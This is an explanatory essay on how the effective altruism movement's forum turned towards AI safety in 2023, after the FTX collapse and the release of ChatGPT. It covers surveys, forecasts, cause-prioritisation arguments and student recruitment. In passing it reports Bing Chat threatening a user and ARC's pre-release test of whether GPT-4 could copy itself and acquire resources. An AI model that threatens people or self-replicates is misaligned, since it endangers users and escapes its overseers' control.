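# How the EA Forum turned towards AI in 2023, after the FTX collapse and ChatGPT

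## What turned the EA Forum towards AI in early 2023?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, among people who wanted to know which charities did the most good per pound. Members divide the world's problems into broad cause areas to work on or donate to. Global health and development is the oldest, and animal welfare has also long been one. Existential risk drew more attention later. It is the risk that something like an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many who work on it believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Those who favour helping beings alive now or soon are often called neartermists.

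Members argue in public on the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs alongside its conferences and its support for local groups. The site is small. Three of its staff, Lizka, Phadke and Clifford (2023), in *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*, put its monthly users at a little under 10,000, of whom 1,000 to 3,000 wrote a post or a comment. Readers vote posts up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, helps decide which posts stay on the front page. A high score can mean that readers thought a post was important, or that nearly everybody felt able to vote on its subject.

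AI safety, the technical and policy work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, was an established topic on the Forum well before 2023. The share of posts tagged AI safety began to climb around autumn 2021. On LessWrong, a sister site that shares the Forum's software and many of its readers, AI posts jumped in April 2022. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), no core topic made up more than 30% of LessWrong's posts in 2021, but by late 2022 the front page was often almost entirely about AI. Both increases began before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither event can have started them.

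### What FTX's collapse removed

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had come into effective altruism through the philosopher William MacAskill. Fortune (2022) reported that he had worked to build a reputation as the most generous billionaire in the world. In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation publicly launched the Future Fund. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes the fund's purpose as making grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

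The fund lasted less than nine months. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. They also wrote that they had fundamental doubts about the integrity of the business funding it. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. More than a million people lost money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

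The movement still had its largest funder, Open Philanthropy. But Bankman-Fried had been among the biggest backers of longtermist causes, as van der Merwe and Stafforini noted in *FTX collapse, value lock-in, and counterarguments to AI x-risk*, an issue of their newsletter on existential risk. The people who lost grants were more likely to work on AI or pandemics than on malaria.

The best early measure of lost trust comes from Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, was already running its 2022 survey of effective altruists when FTX collapsed. In December, working with CEA, it added questions about the crisis. These were answered by 1,312 people, of whom 1,012 were taking the main survey and 300 had already finished it and returned through a separate link. Respondents rated their current satisfaction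 with the community and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale, and the median fell from 8 to 7. About 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and 31% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles.

Asking people in December how they felt at the start of November is unreliable, since unhappy people may remember the past as better than it was. Rethink Priorities therefore also tracked the ratings by the date each person answered the main survey, and these fell after the crash too. Keener members tend to answer early, which could also have produced a fall, but ratings fell at every level of engagement. Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the most disillusioned may have left without answering or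 answered specifically to complain, and the survey mostly reaches people who are at least moderately involved. The survey also closed on 1 January 2023, before further scandals, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's apology for an old offensive email and reports of sexual harassment in the movement.

Rethink Priorities called the half-point fall significant but small. One Forum reader objected that such scales in practice return averages between about 7 and 9.5, which would make half a point a fifth of the usable range. Later figures favour the reader's view that the fall was larger than it looked. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compiled public data on what people did rather than what they felt. The EA Newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month before the crash and lost 153 a month afterwards. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate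 a share of their income, ran about 70% below the year before. The number of donors to EA Funds had grown year on year in every month since 2017, but by September 2023 it was down by about 20%. The figures don't show how much of this was due to disgust and how much to a shortage of money for outreach. One exception was 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that grew out of the movement and had long recommended work on AI, which showed no large effect.

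The FTX collapse could also have shifted the Forum towards AI by driving some people away. In the survey, respondents who gave more weight to longtermist causes reported fewer concerns and more trust in the central organisations than those who favoured neartermist causes. If the more troubled respondents had left, the remaining Forum would have leaned further towards AI without anybody changing their mind. This may have happened to a small extent, but Rethink Priorities found no group whose satisfaction had fallen significantly more than the others', and nobody has shown that departures were lopsided enough to matter.

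### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy, when much of the movement was focused on other things. In their New Year issue, van der Merwe and Stafforini still named the fall of FTX as the most significant development of the preceding months. The AI debate they summarised was mostly about arguments. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had listed weak points in the standard case for existential risk and separately proposed that people worried about AI consider trying to slow it down. Carl Shulman, a longtermist researcher, replied that governments and the public did not yet support even modest measures. He compared the idea to climate activists in 1950 demanding an immediate ban on the sale of cars.

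By late January, the commercial consequences of ChatGPT were getting attention on the Forum. Users gave 173 points to a link to a New York Times report that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI because of competition from OpenAI.

Microsoft's Bing Chat followed in February. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and threatened a user who had tweeted about it. Stafforini and van der Merwe (2023) collected conflicting reactions in *Future Matters #8*. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called the system "blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought the threats were no sign of dangerous goals, since the model was acting out characters from its training text. He worried more about companies rushing to release systems they barely understood. Around the same time, he took leave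 from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety himself.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. It had given an early version to the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. Forum readers who had spent years thinking about such scenarios now saw a leading company test for one before a launch. Many of them also shortened their timelines, their estimates of when AI would be able to do most human intellectual work.

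The press had begun to cover AI risk. The columnist Ezra Klein wrote about it in the New York Times, and Stafforini and van der Merwe found the column's publication and warm reception more noteworthy than its content. They also reported a Monmouth poll in which 55% of Americans were worried that AI could threaten human existence. On 23 March a Forum user posted a collection of such coverage under the title "The Overton Window widens", a reference to the range of opinions that respectable people can voice. Others shared a transcript from NBC Nightly News and a South Park episode about ChatGPT.

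The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, then published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within weeks it had more than 2,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. About three months earlier, Shulman had thought a milder version of this request premature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, wrote in Time that six months was far too short.

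### How large the turn was

In a rough hand count of titles, 12 of 50 consecutive posts (24%) from 20 to 24 January 2023 were about AI, compared with about 20 of 50 (roughly 40%) from 20 to 24 March. The March figure is approximate because some posts were borderline, such as one on whether short timelines should put people off a PhD. The standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, so chance could explain a good part of the rise. The March posts also date from the week after GPT-4's release, when a burst of writing about AI was to be expected. They do not reflect the pause letter, which is dated 22 March but became widely known only the following week.

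People were writing more about AI, but votes did not go mainly to posts warning of its dangers. The three March posts with the most karma were a commentary on a Time article about FTX (302 points), a conference speech by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons for effective altruism from the past year (265), and an assessment by the charity evaluator GiveWell of another group's analysis of a mental health charity (243). The top AI post, with 166, was a list of objections to Yudkowsky's pessimism. The top post in the January sample, with 438, was Nuño Sempere's account of why he doubted the case for existential risk from AI.

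Data for the whole year support both parts of this claim. In *EA EDA* (2024), the Forum user JWS counted the tags on every post from 2023 and found that AI safety became the most frequent topic in March and remained so for the rest of the year. It ranked third by both comments and total karma, behind the tags "Community" and "Building effective altruism". The older causes also grew over the year, with global health rising from 9.9% of posts to 14.7% and animal welfare from 7.9% to 13.9%, perhaps partly because of the December giving season. The topics that declined were those about the movement itself. JWS also cautioned against treating the Forum as representative of the movement, because writing an opinion about AI from first principles takes little knowledge compared with assessing a nutrition trial.

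Meanwhile, the Forum's staff had changed what readers saw. Posts about the community drew votes from everyone, and there were many of them after FTX. Lizka and colleagues worried that the voting system was producing more engagement with these posts than users endorsed. On 10 February they began a test that moved community posts from the main list to their own section lower on the page, which showed three at a time. In March Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023) announced in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* that the section would stay, now collapsed by default, and added tabs for single topics such as AI safety. They had heard from at least 20 people in interviews and 45 in a survey, and most were pleased. Engagement with community posts had dropped by 8%, compared with 7% for the Forum as a whole, but without a control group these numbers cannot isolate the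 effect of the change. Still, because community posts had left the main list, a visitor in late March would have seen more AI on the front page than the same set of posts would have produced in January.

### A third wave?

In June Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, tried to get the movement's leaders to discuss strategy in public. He felt there had been too little of this, especially from people in charge of organisations (West, 2023, *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)*). About half of those he approached agreed to write something. In *Some Reflections on EA Strategy Fortnight*, West (2023) judged that the event had made public the kind of conversations he was having in private, though the karma did not always go to the posts he thought most important. The highest-scoring post in the event's index, *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023), is about funding shortages and has 386 points.

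West's own contribution, "Third Wave Effective Altruism", appeared on 17 June and received 233. He offered a deliberately simple history:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2017 | 2017–2023 |
| Scarcest resource | Money | Talent |
| Main request | Donate to effective charities | Change career |
| Main audience | Middle- and upper-middle-class people | Students and early-career professionals |
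| Flagship cause | Global health and development | Longtermism |

West listed a third wave, starting in 2023, with question marks under it. He suspected that one had begun because there was much less money, after FTX failed and technology shares and cryptocurrency fell, and because AI safety had become relatively mainstream. If he had to choose a starting date, it would be 22 March 2023, the date of the pause letter. He was not sure that the wave existed, and he asked people to argue that it did not.

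One commenter preferred to date the change from 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned, because the movement had lost its reputation and its confidence in its own rise, and everything else took months to emerge. Another reckoned that, leaving FTX aside, funding was about where it had been. American shares were within 6% of their record, and Meta, the source of Open Philanthropy's wealth, had recovered to its highest price since January 2022. A commenter who had read an early draft suspected that effective altruists react too quickly to the mood of their own circles and too slowly to changes in the world, and could not yet tell which was happening here. The account of the earlier waves also fits poorly with the Forum's tags. If attention had shifted from global health to longtermism, posts tagged "Global health and development" should have reached half their total first,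 but posts tagged "Longtermism" did.

Choosing between November and March as the turning point means choosing between causes, and the events of March better explain the growth in AI posts. The number of posts was already rising before either date, and it rose faster as new models came out and AI made headlines. FTX's money had gone heavily to longtermist work, so its loss should, if anything, have left fewer people with the means to work on AI and write about it.

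The collapse matters more for explaining which topic AI overtook. In January and February, the Forum was full of posts about scandal and reform, which had begun with FTX and continued with later revelations. AI safety was the fastest-growing topic, so it took first place as people tired of the scandals and staff moved posts about them down the page. The Forum was also losing readers. *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) reports that Forum use peaked with the crash in November 2022, kept falling steadily through 2024, and levelled off only in the first half of 2025.

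## Did short timelines mean that AI should come before every other cause?

As the number of AI posts grew, some people argued that work on malaria, factory farming or even pandemics might no longer make sense if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, was only a decade or so away. Whether that follows depends on how good the forecasts were and on how an early AGI would change the value of work on other causes.

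### An alarm and its retraction

The argument for putting AI first because of short timelines is older than ChatGPT. In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator. Within days, a LessWrong user published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The user saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and argued that EA leaders should therefore turn the whole community towards advocacy among AI experts, with the goal of limiting computing power. The post reached readers beyond its usual audience when the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

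Many replies were about the plan or the lack of one. A reader who knew some of the movement's leaders feared that the community would lose its credibility and its ability to think carefully by campaigning without a clear aim. Another expected that if the alarm succeeded, governments would respond with hasty bans. The author withdrew the call on 10 April, calling it rash, but stood by the forecast.

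Some later readers decided that the post had been right and its critics wrong. One added that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction. It came out more than seven months after, and the reader may have misread the American date 4/10/2022 as 4 October. The critics who put the chance of AGI within ten years below 10% look worse now than they did then. But the author's window runs from April 2025 to April 2029, so it is too early to judge the forecast, and fast progress would not have made the plan good. One reader who agreed with the post about the speed of progress still asked what anybody should have done.

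### How the forecasts moved

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023) posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on the Forum. The combined forecasts of members of Metaculus, a forecasting website, now put "weak" AGI a little over two years away and AGI about ten years away. Yudkowsky had argued that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI, and Leong wondered whether these forecasts were one.

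| When members forecast | Weak AGI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weak version requires a single system to pass four tests. It must converse in text well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, from an old chatbot contest, and score at least 90% on a test of using common sense to work out what pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than about 100 hours of play. The stronger version adds harder tests, including physical tasks with a robot.

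Some of these conditions have little to do with ability. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, which is unlikely for a model trained on much of the internet, and companies rarely publish their training data. A judge can also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids. The question was still open after mid-2025, so the March 2023 forecast was wrong, but this is weaker evidence about AI progress than it seems. According to Metaculus, the median for weak AGI moved from June 2028 to September 2027 during 2026. The date for the stronger question is now more than two years earlier than the one that alarmed Leong.

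Trends in forecasts are a poor guide by themselves. A LessWrong reader extrapolated from the Metaculus estimates made since the start of 2022 and found that AGI was getting closer by 16 years each year, which meant it would arrive on 31 October 2023.

Forecasts with clearer questions have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than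 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

The movement's own institutions had been among those forecasting longer timelines. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford of promoting timelines that were too long and letting those timelines guide funding. Its main example is a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had a median about 30 years away. The author invited readers to refute the charge, and one published estimate is weak evidence of how funders chose grants.

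### The doubters, and the fear of crying wolf

*Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* made the most detailed case against short timelines on the Forum in 2023. It argued that such models learn associations between words without forming the flexible concepts that people have. They invent facts because of this design, and a little more engineering would not fix the problem. It also argued that progress would almost certainly slow a great deal, as training costs reached tens of billions of dollars within about five years and good text ran out, and that businesses would take decades to adapt. It concluded that AI might exceed people at a wide range of tasks in thirty or fifty years, but almost certainly not in five or ten.

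The forecast of a slowdown has been wrong so far. Todd found that progress had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, as companies added new training methods and let models reason for longer before answering. The expectation of slow economic change has been more accurate. In a comment on Leong's post, the Forum user titotal predicted that there would be no AGI for ten years and that an AI bubble would deflate once people saw how poorly deep learning worked without enormous datasets. There was no sign of a deflating bubble in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. The AGI prediction runs until 2033.

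Others worried that the public would stop taking the warnings seriously if no disaster soon followed. In mid-2023 one researcher, who thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, imagined how things would look in 2028. The public would remember that experts had talked about extinction, see no sign of it, and dismiss AI risk along with *Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about the exhaustion of the world's resources. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. The researcher advised saying openly that the date was uncertain and cooperating with people working on AI's present harms, who might seem to have been right.

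One reply was that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that nobody would feel misled. But another reader expected useful and apparently harmless products to make the public less willing to believe in a danger it had not seen. AI's progress since then makes embarrassment in 2028 less likely, though the public could still become complacent. This objection concerns how people should talk about AI, so somebody could accept all of it and still think AI is the most important cause.

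### Four arguments for putting AI first

A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon isn't enough to show which cause should come first. Forum users added different premises to make that case, so an objection that defeats one of their arguments may not defeat the others.

The most sweeping argument for putting AI first was that AGI would arrive within about twenty years and either kill everyone or solve, or at least transform, the problems that other causes address. Since people could still influence which of these happened, the argument went, they should work on that. A Forum user who put it this way had once dismissed AI safety as a career but had since taken an operations job in it. The user saw a "schism" between colleagues who expected the world to change completely and other effective altruists who planned as if life in twenty years would look much the same. The post was tentative,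 and readers warned that talk of a schism could help create one. The argument's weakest premise is that AI will either cause extinction or solve everything, since it might leave many problems in place or make them worse.

A narrower argument, from 2022, applies only to longtermists, who want humanity to survive and good things to grow for a very long time. It holds that AI will do more than anything else to determine both, and that no other risk comes close. It concludes that most longtermists should work on AI or on something that influences it, which could include fundraising, psychology or fiction. The author relied on Toby Ord's estimate that AI is about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, and thought that even this overstated the risk from pandemics, because humanity could still recover from one that killed almost everybody if a thousand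 or so survivors could rebuild.

Commenters attacked the last premise. They argued that a collapse that killed 99% of people might still keep humanity from ever recovering its prospects, and that anyone who could describe a plausible extinction by pandemic would have good reason not to post it. The author replied that if a collapse had a 10% chance of permanently ruining the future, and AI also had a 10% chance of doing so, pandemics would need a 5% chance of causing a collapse to pose even a twentieth of AI's risk. The author concluded that 19 of every 20 longtermists should work on AI. The author assumed linear returns, meaning that each extra person achieves as much as the last, but in that case all 20 should join whichever cause is better. Splitting people in proportion to risk is right only if returns diminish in a particular way.

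The third argument was that AI safety was neglected. About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, according to an estimate that circulated in early 2023, while perhaps 100,000 worked on machine learning in general. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff worked on aligning systems smarter than their makers. At the time, companies made chatbots behave largely by having people rate their answers, a method that fails once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. If a new AI system proposed 100,000 lines of code for its successor and a safety plan, nobody could check either. The problem looked solvable with enough good researchers, so each additional one would help a lot.

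A psychologist among the commenters denied that alignment was solvable, arguing that the values of people and the interests of nations and species conflict, so no system could serve them all. In the psychologist's view, promising a solution only encouraged companies to go faster. Another commenter thought the target was too high, because an AI that followed the wishes of almost any ordinary person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. The comparison with machine learning has a further weakness as an argument for putting AI first. It shows that AI companies spent too little on safety, but not that a donor should stop funding malaria prevention. That would require comparing what the next researcher would achieve with what the next shipment of bednets would.

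The most urgent argument came in a May 2023 post, which claimed that AGI was practically here. It argued that about $10 billion would buy a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4, that the next model might help design its own successor within weeks, and that safety research was years behind. It therefore called on everyone to drop what they were doing and campaign for a worldwide moratorium, a much stronger demand than the open letter's six-month pause. This was meant as an emergency measure, after which people could return to their earlier causes. Critics answered that being able to afford a larger model does not make it capable of explosive self-improvement, and that confronting the AI companies had its own risks. The post suggested that there might be only months left, and more than three years have now passed. That counts against its timetable, but not against the proposal for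 a moratorium.

The first and last of these arguments don't depend on longtermism. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to prevent that.

### What an early AGI does to slow work

Short timelines also directly reduce the number of years in which the benefits of other causes count. The following illustration, which is not an estimate, assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and that only benefits before then count. A programme whose benefits spread evenly over *D* years then keeps a share (1 − e^(−λD)) / (λD) of its value, where λ is 0.693 divided by the median number of years until AGI.

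| Benefits spread over | Median arrival in 30 years | Median arrival in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 65% | 34% |
| 2 years | 98% | 93% |

The 30-year median is roughly Cotra's in 2020, and the 10-year median is roughly the one Leong reported in 2023. Shortening the median from 30 years to 10 only slightly reduces the expected value of the two-year programme but almost halves that of the 40-year programme. If the 40-year programme would do twice as much good in a world without AGI, its expected value is higher than the two-year programme's with a 30-year median (1.31 against 0.98) but lower with a 10-year median (0.68 against 0.93).

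Tristan Cook built a fuller model on this idea in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022). He divided projects into fast ones, such as pain relief, whose effects end when the spending does, and slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws. Each year a funder chooses how much to spend on each type, while the remaining money earns interest and the effects of earlier slow projects fade. In his example, the best fast projects achieve five times as much in their first year as the slow ones but only a quarter as much in the long run. When Cook moved the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030, the best plan shifted towards fast projects. The model also allows for the chance that funders get a year's warning of AGI, in which case they should immediately spend everything on fast projects.

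Cook described the model as fragile and meant for illustration, and endorsed its advice only weakly. Its central assumption, that slow projects do nothing after AGI, is questionable. Most of the benefit of a bednet, for example, is the decades of life ahead of a child who does not die of malaria. Those decades disappear if AGI kills everyone, but if AGI goes well and people live longer and better lives, saving the child was worth far more than anyone had estimated. A commenter on a later post thought that timelines should hardly affect a donor's willingness to buy a net, because it lasts about three years, but that leaves out these later decades.

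More importantly, the model contains no AI safety projects. A global health funder can use it to choose pain relief over schooling, but not to decide whether to leave global health for AI. That decision requires an estimate of how much AI work achieves, and discounting the alternatives doesn't provide one.

### Useless, or merely outweighed?

By 2025 people working on other causes were hearing at conferences that their work might be pointless. The same idea appeared in May in the title of a post, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* One reader replied that they had no obvious way of influencing AI but could spend money productively on global health. The person who answered agreed that this was true of the average effective altruist, but said some people could move into AI policy. It is much safer to assume that a movement can still influence AI than that any one of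 its members can.

In July a group of researchers examined the strong claim that AI makes other work useless or nearly so. They found three arguments for it, and thought all three relied on assumptions beyond short timelines.

One argument for putting AI first is that well-behaved AI will solve the other problems anyway. Even if it does so in five years, reducing deaths and suffering until then is worthwhile. Inventions also need factories, legal approval and political support before they can help people. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, yet political decisions in the United States have removed money and clinics that delivered them, with an estimated 14 million deaths as a result between 2025 and 2030. An AI that faithfully served present human preferences could also make factory farming cheaper and larger. One commenter replied that they expected AI to cut the time needed to build factories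 for meat substitutes to a couple of years. The researchers agreed that their argument was weak on this point and put more weight on people's reluctance to eat meat substitutes.

The second argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. But if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, other work keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases. Nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of a vaccination campaign, and few people conclude that all other work should stop. Ord put the risk from AI over a century at one in ten and that from nuclear weapons at one in a thousand, which is a reason to spend much more on AI but not to spend nothing on other causes. This reply weakens as the probability of doom rises. For someone who puts it at 90%, other work would lose nine-tenths of its long-term value.

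The third is to save money and wait until AI has changed the world, because present plans will soon be out of date. The researchers answered that organisations lose their experts while they wait, and that AI projects face the same uncertainty. They also noted that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government, unless something unforeseeable happened.

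These replies deal well with the claim that other work is useless. But commenters pointed out that many people who put AI first do so because they think it is a much bigger problem, whether or not it makes other work less valuable. The researchers had set that comparison aside as too large a project. Another commenter suggested a middle position, that AGI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other work. Suppose factory farming work keeps 30% of its value. A donor who used to think it five times as good as the best AI project should still prefer it, by 1.5 to one, while a donor who thought the two about equal should now switch to AI. The researchers would not accept a standard discount, because AI also makes some work more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more once a chatbot can supply the missing expertise.

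A Forum user had already gone through such cases when answering a question about how AI progress affects other causes. The answer imagined 500 years of technological change happening in five. The risk from engineered pandemics would rise, because governments would have less time to react to better biotechnology. In global health, saving lives would become more valuable relative to raising incomes, because later growth would far exceed today's economic gains. In animal welfare, research into cultivated meat would become less valuable, since AI would soon do it anyway, while changing the attitudes of politicians and AI developers could matter for a very long time.

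In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill argued more broadly that the movement should take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power and the governance of space. Under such a broad definition of AI work, an animal advocate who tries to influence what AI systems learn about animals is already working on AI, so "AI first" gives them no reason to leave their cause.

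## How did careers and community building shift towards AI safety?

Forum readers who accepted that AI was the top priority still had to decide what to do about it. Many were students, and a PhD takes three to seven years. If AGI might arrive before they graduated, they risked spending the most important years in training.

### Work now or train first?

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought this worry was overrated. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), published on 22 March 2023, began with a Metaculus forecast for AGI that had a median of July 2027. That median meant only that forecasters saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. They gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's conditions, 25% that it would do so before August 2024, 7% that it would do so in 2027, 41% that it would do so only after January 2029, six years from when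 he was writing, and 11% that it would not do so before 2050.

Lawsen used these numbers to estimate how much impact a delay would lose, assuming that work done after AGI is worthless. Leaving out the 9%, the chance that AGI has not arrived after six years is 41/91, or 45%, so a career that starts six years late keeps about 45% of its value. Training that slightly more than doubled a person's impact would make up for the delay.

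He thought the real loss from doing a PhD was even smaller, because PhD students produce research, which makes the degree more like a junior research job than six more years of school. Some careers also require a doctorate, so skipping it would not get people into them sooner. Since forecasts of AGI are unreliable, he advised people to worry less about the median forecast and more about whether a particular PhD and supervisor suited them. He conceded that the uncertainty also makes a very early arrival more likely, that academics have less access to the most advanced models, and that many people should not do a PhD regardless of when AGI arrives.

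In a simple model where AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and no one retires, a six-year delay keeps 2^(−6/*m*) of a career's value, where *m* is the median number of years until AGI. The delay therefore loses more of that value when timelines are shorter.

| Median arrival | Value kept after a six-year delay | Increase in impact needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 87% | 1.15 times |
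| 10 years | 66% | 1.5 times |
| 5 years | 44% | 2.3 times |

How well a PhD suits someone could easily matter more than the difference between the first two rows. With a median AGI timeline of five years, the training has to be very useful to be worthwhile. One commenter similarly argued that shortening a timeline from 25 years to 20 should change little, but that the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

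The commenter's main objection was that Lawsen had treated every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. The AI safety community was probably growing by at least 40% a year, so people recruited early could recruit others. Some research steps must also happen in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years. The commenter thought that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Lawsen agreed that the model should include this effect but listed opposing effects. Work done just before AGI can draw on a better idea of what AGI will look like, and experienced researchers become more useful as beginners join. A PhD also mostly replaces someone's least experienced years of work.

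*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that people learn fastest from quick feedback, while a doctoral student may see a supervisor once a week and wait years to learn whether a project worked. But an independent researcher who had skipped a PhD, partly because industry paid better, told Lawsen that without one it had been harder to meet academics, learn rigour and gain credibility.

### Two kinds of student group

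The people who ran student groups had to decide what to recruit for. Kuhan Jeyapragasan had run an effective altruism group at Stanford before helping to set up MIT AI Alignment, an AI safety student group. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), written for West's strategy fortnight in June, he argued that more resources should go to recruiting people for AI safety itself. He assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the best way to do good, so he was not addressing people who favoured other causes.

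His main evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes after similar amounts of outreach. The AI safety programmes also attracted around two dozen students who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience, very few of whom took part in effective altruism programmes. He reported roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though he thought the ratios were slightly lower. Graduate students and professors also engaged more with AI safety groups, which he attributed to the technical content.

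Jeyapragasan also thought that scandals had justifiably damaged the name "effective altruism". But the scandals had affected students less than he expected, and many of them saw FTX's collapse as a story about cryptocurrency. His stronger argument was that many people working full-time on existential risk from AI were not mainly motivated by impartial altruism, so there was little reason to make people accept it before they worked on AI risk.

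This is one organiser's account of about a year. He counted applications, which take students little effort, and nobody yet knew how many would lead to careers. The AI programme drew more AI talent than the general one, as might be expected in the year of ChatGPT. Still, the figures suggest that the two kinds of group reached different people. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon also saw strong interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between those who attended each kind of group.

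Jeyapragasan's own main doubt was that existential risk from AI had become much less neglected, so telling students about it might achieve far less than it had six months earlier. He also noted that effective altruism groups had a longer track record, and that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to AI through them. He worried too that earlier writing and recruitment about AI safety had sped up the development of more powerful AI, perhaps by more than it had helped safety. *AI Safety University Groups*, which makes a similar case for such groups based on a semester's experience, also warns that careless recruitment could increase interest in accelerating AI.

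In the comments, Jeyapragasan guessed that recruitment would still be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, because so many people were already rushing into AI. One estimate put the actual ratio at about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, although its author did not trust it. Others thought this too optimistic, because they knew people who had gone into capabilities after failing to find safety jobs, and had heard participants in SERI MATS, a research training programme, joke about having to do the same.

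The guesses for the acceptable ratio and the actual ratio differ by a factor of 200. The sceptics could therefore be right that the guess for the actual ratio was far off, and the conclusion would still hold unless the guess for the acceptable ratio was also badly wrong. Nobody had evidence for the acceptable ratio. There is now some evidence about careers from MATS, as the programme is now called. It reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though it is far more selective than a student group.

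### The case for keeping EA groups

Rob Gledhill, who worked on CEA's support for groups, wanted both effective altruism groups and AI safety groups. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) noted that 42% of respondents to a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists had mentioned local groups. He argued that asking how to do the most good attracted talented people whom AI safety would not, and he wanted some of them making decisions when advanced AI arrived. He also argued that effective altruists' network would still be useful if AI risk turned out differently from what they expected. But if all the best organisers moved to AI safety, effective altruism groups could become irrelevant or disappear.

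Gledhill also thought AI safety would go better if effective altruists were not a large majority of those working on it. He wrote that they could be too trusting of one another and too quick to dismiss outsiders, and that FTX had made this more worrying. He wanted groups to be open about AI safety being many members' best guess, and to hold fewer social events and more discussions. A reader objected that many people had joined for other reasons and would never suit AI work. The reader added that a focus on recruitment overlooks how a community helps people stick with the careers they have already chosen.

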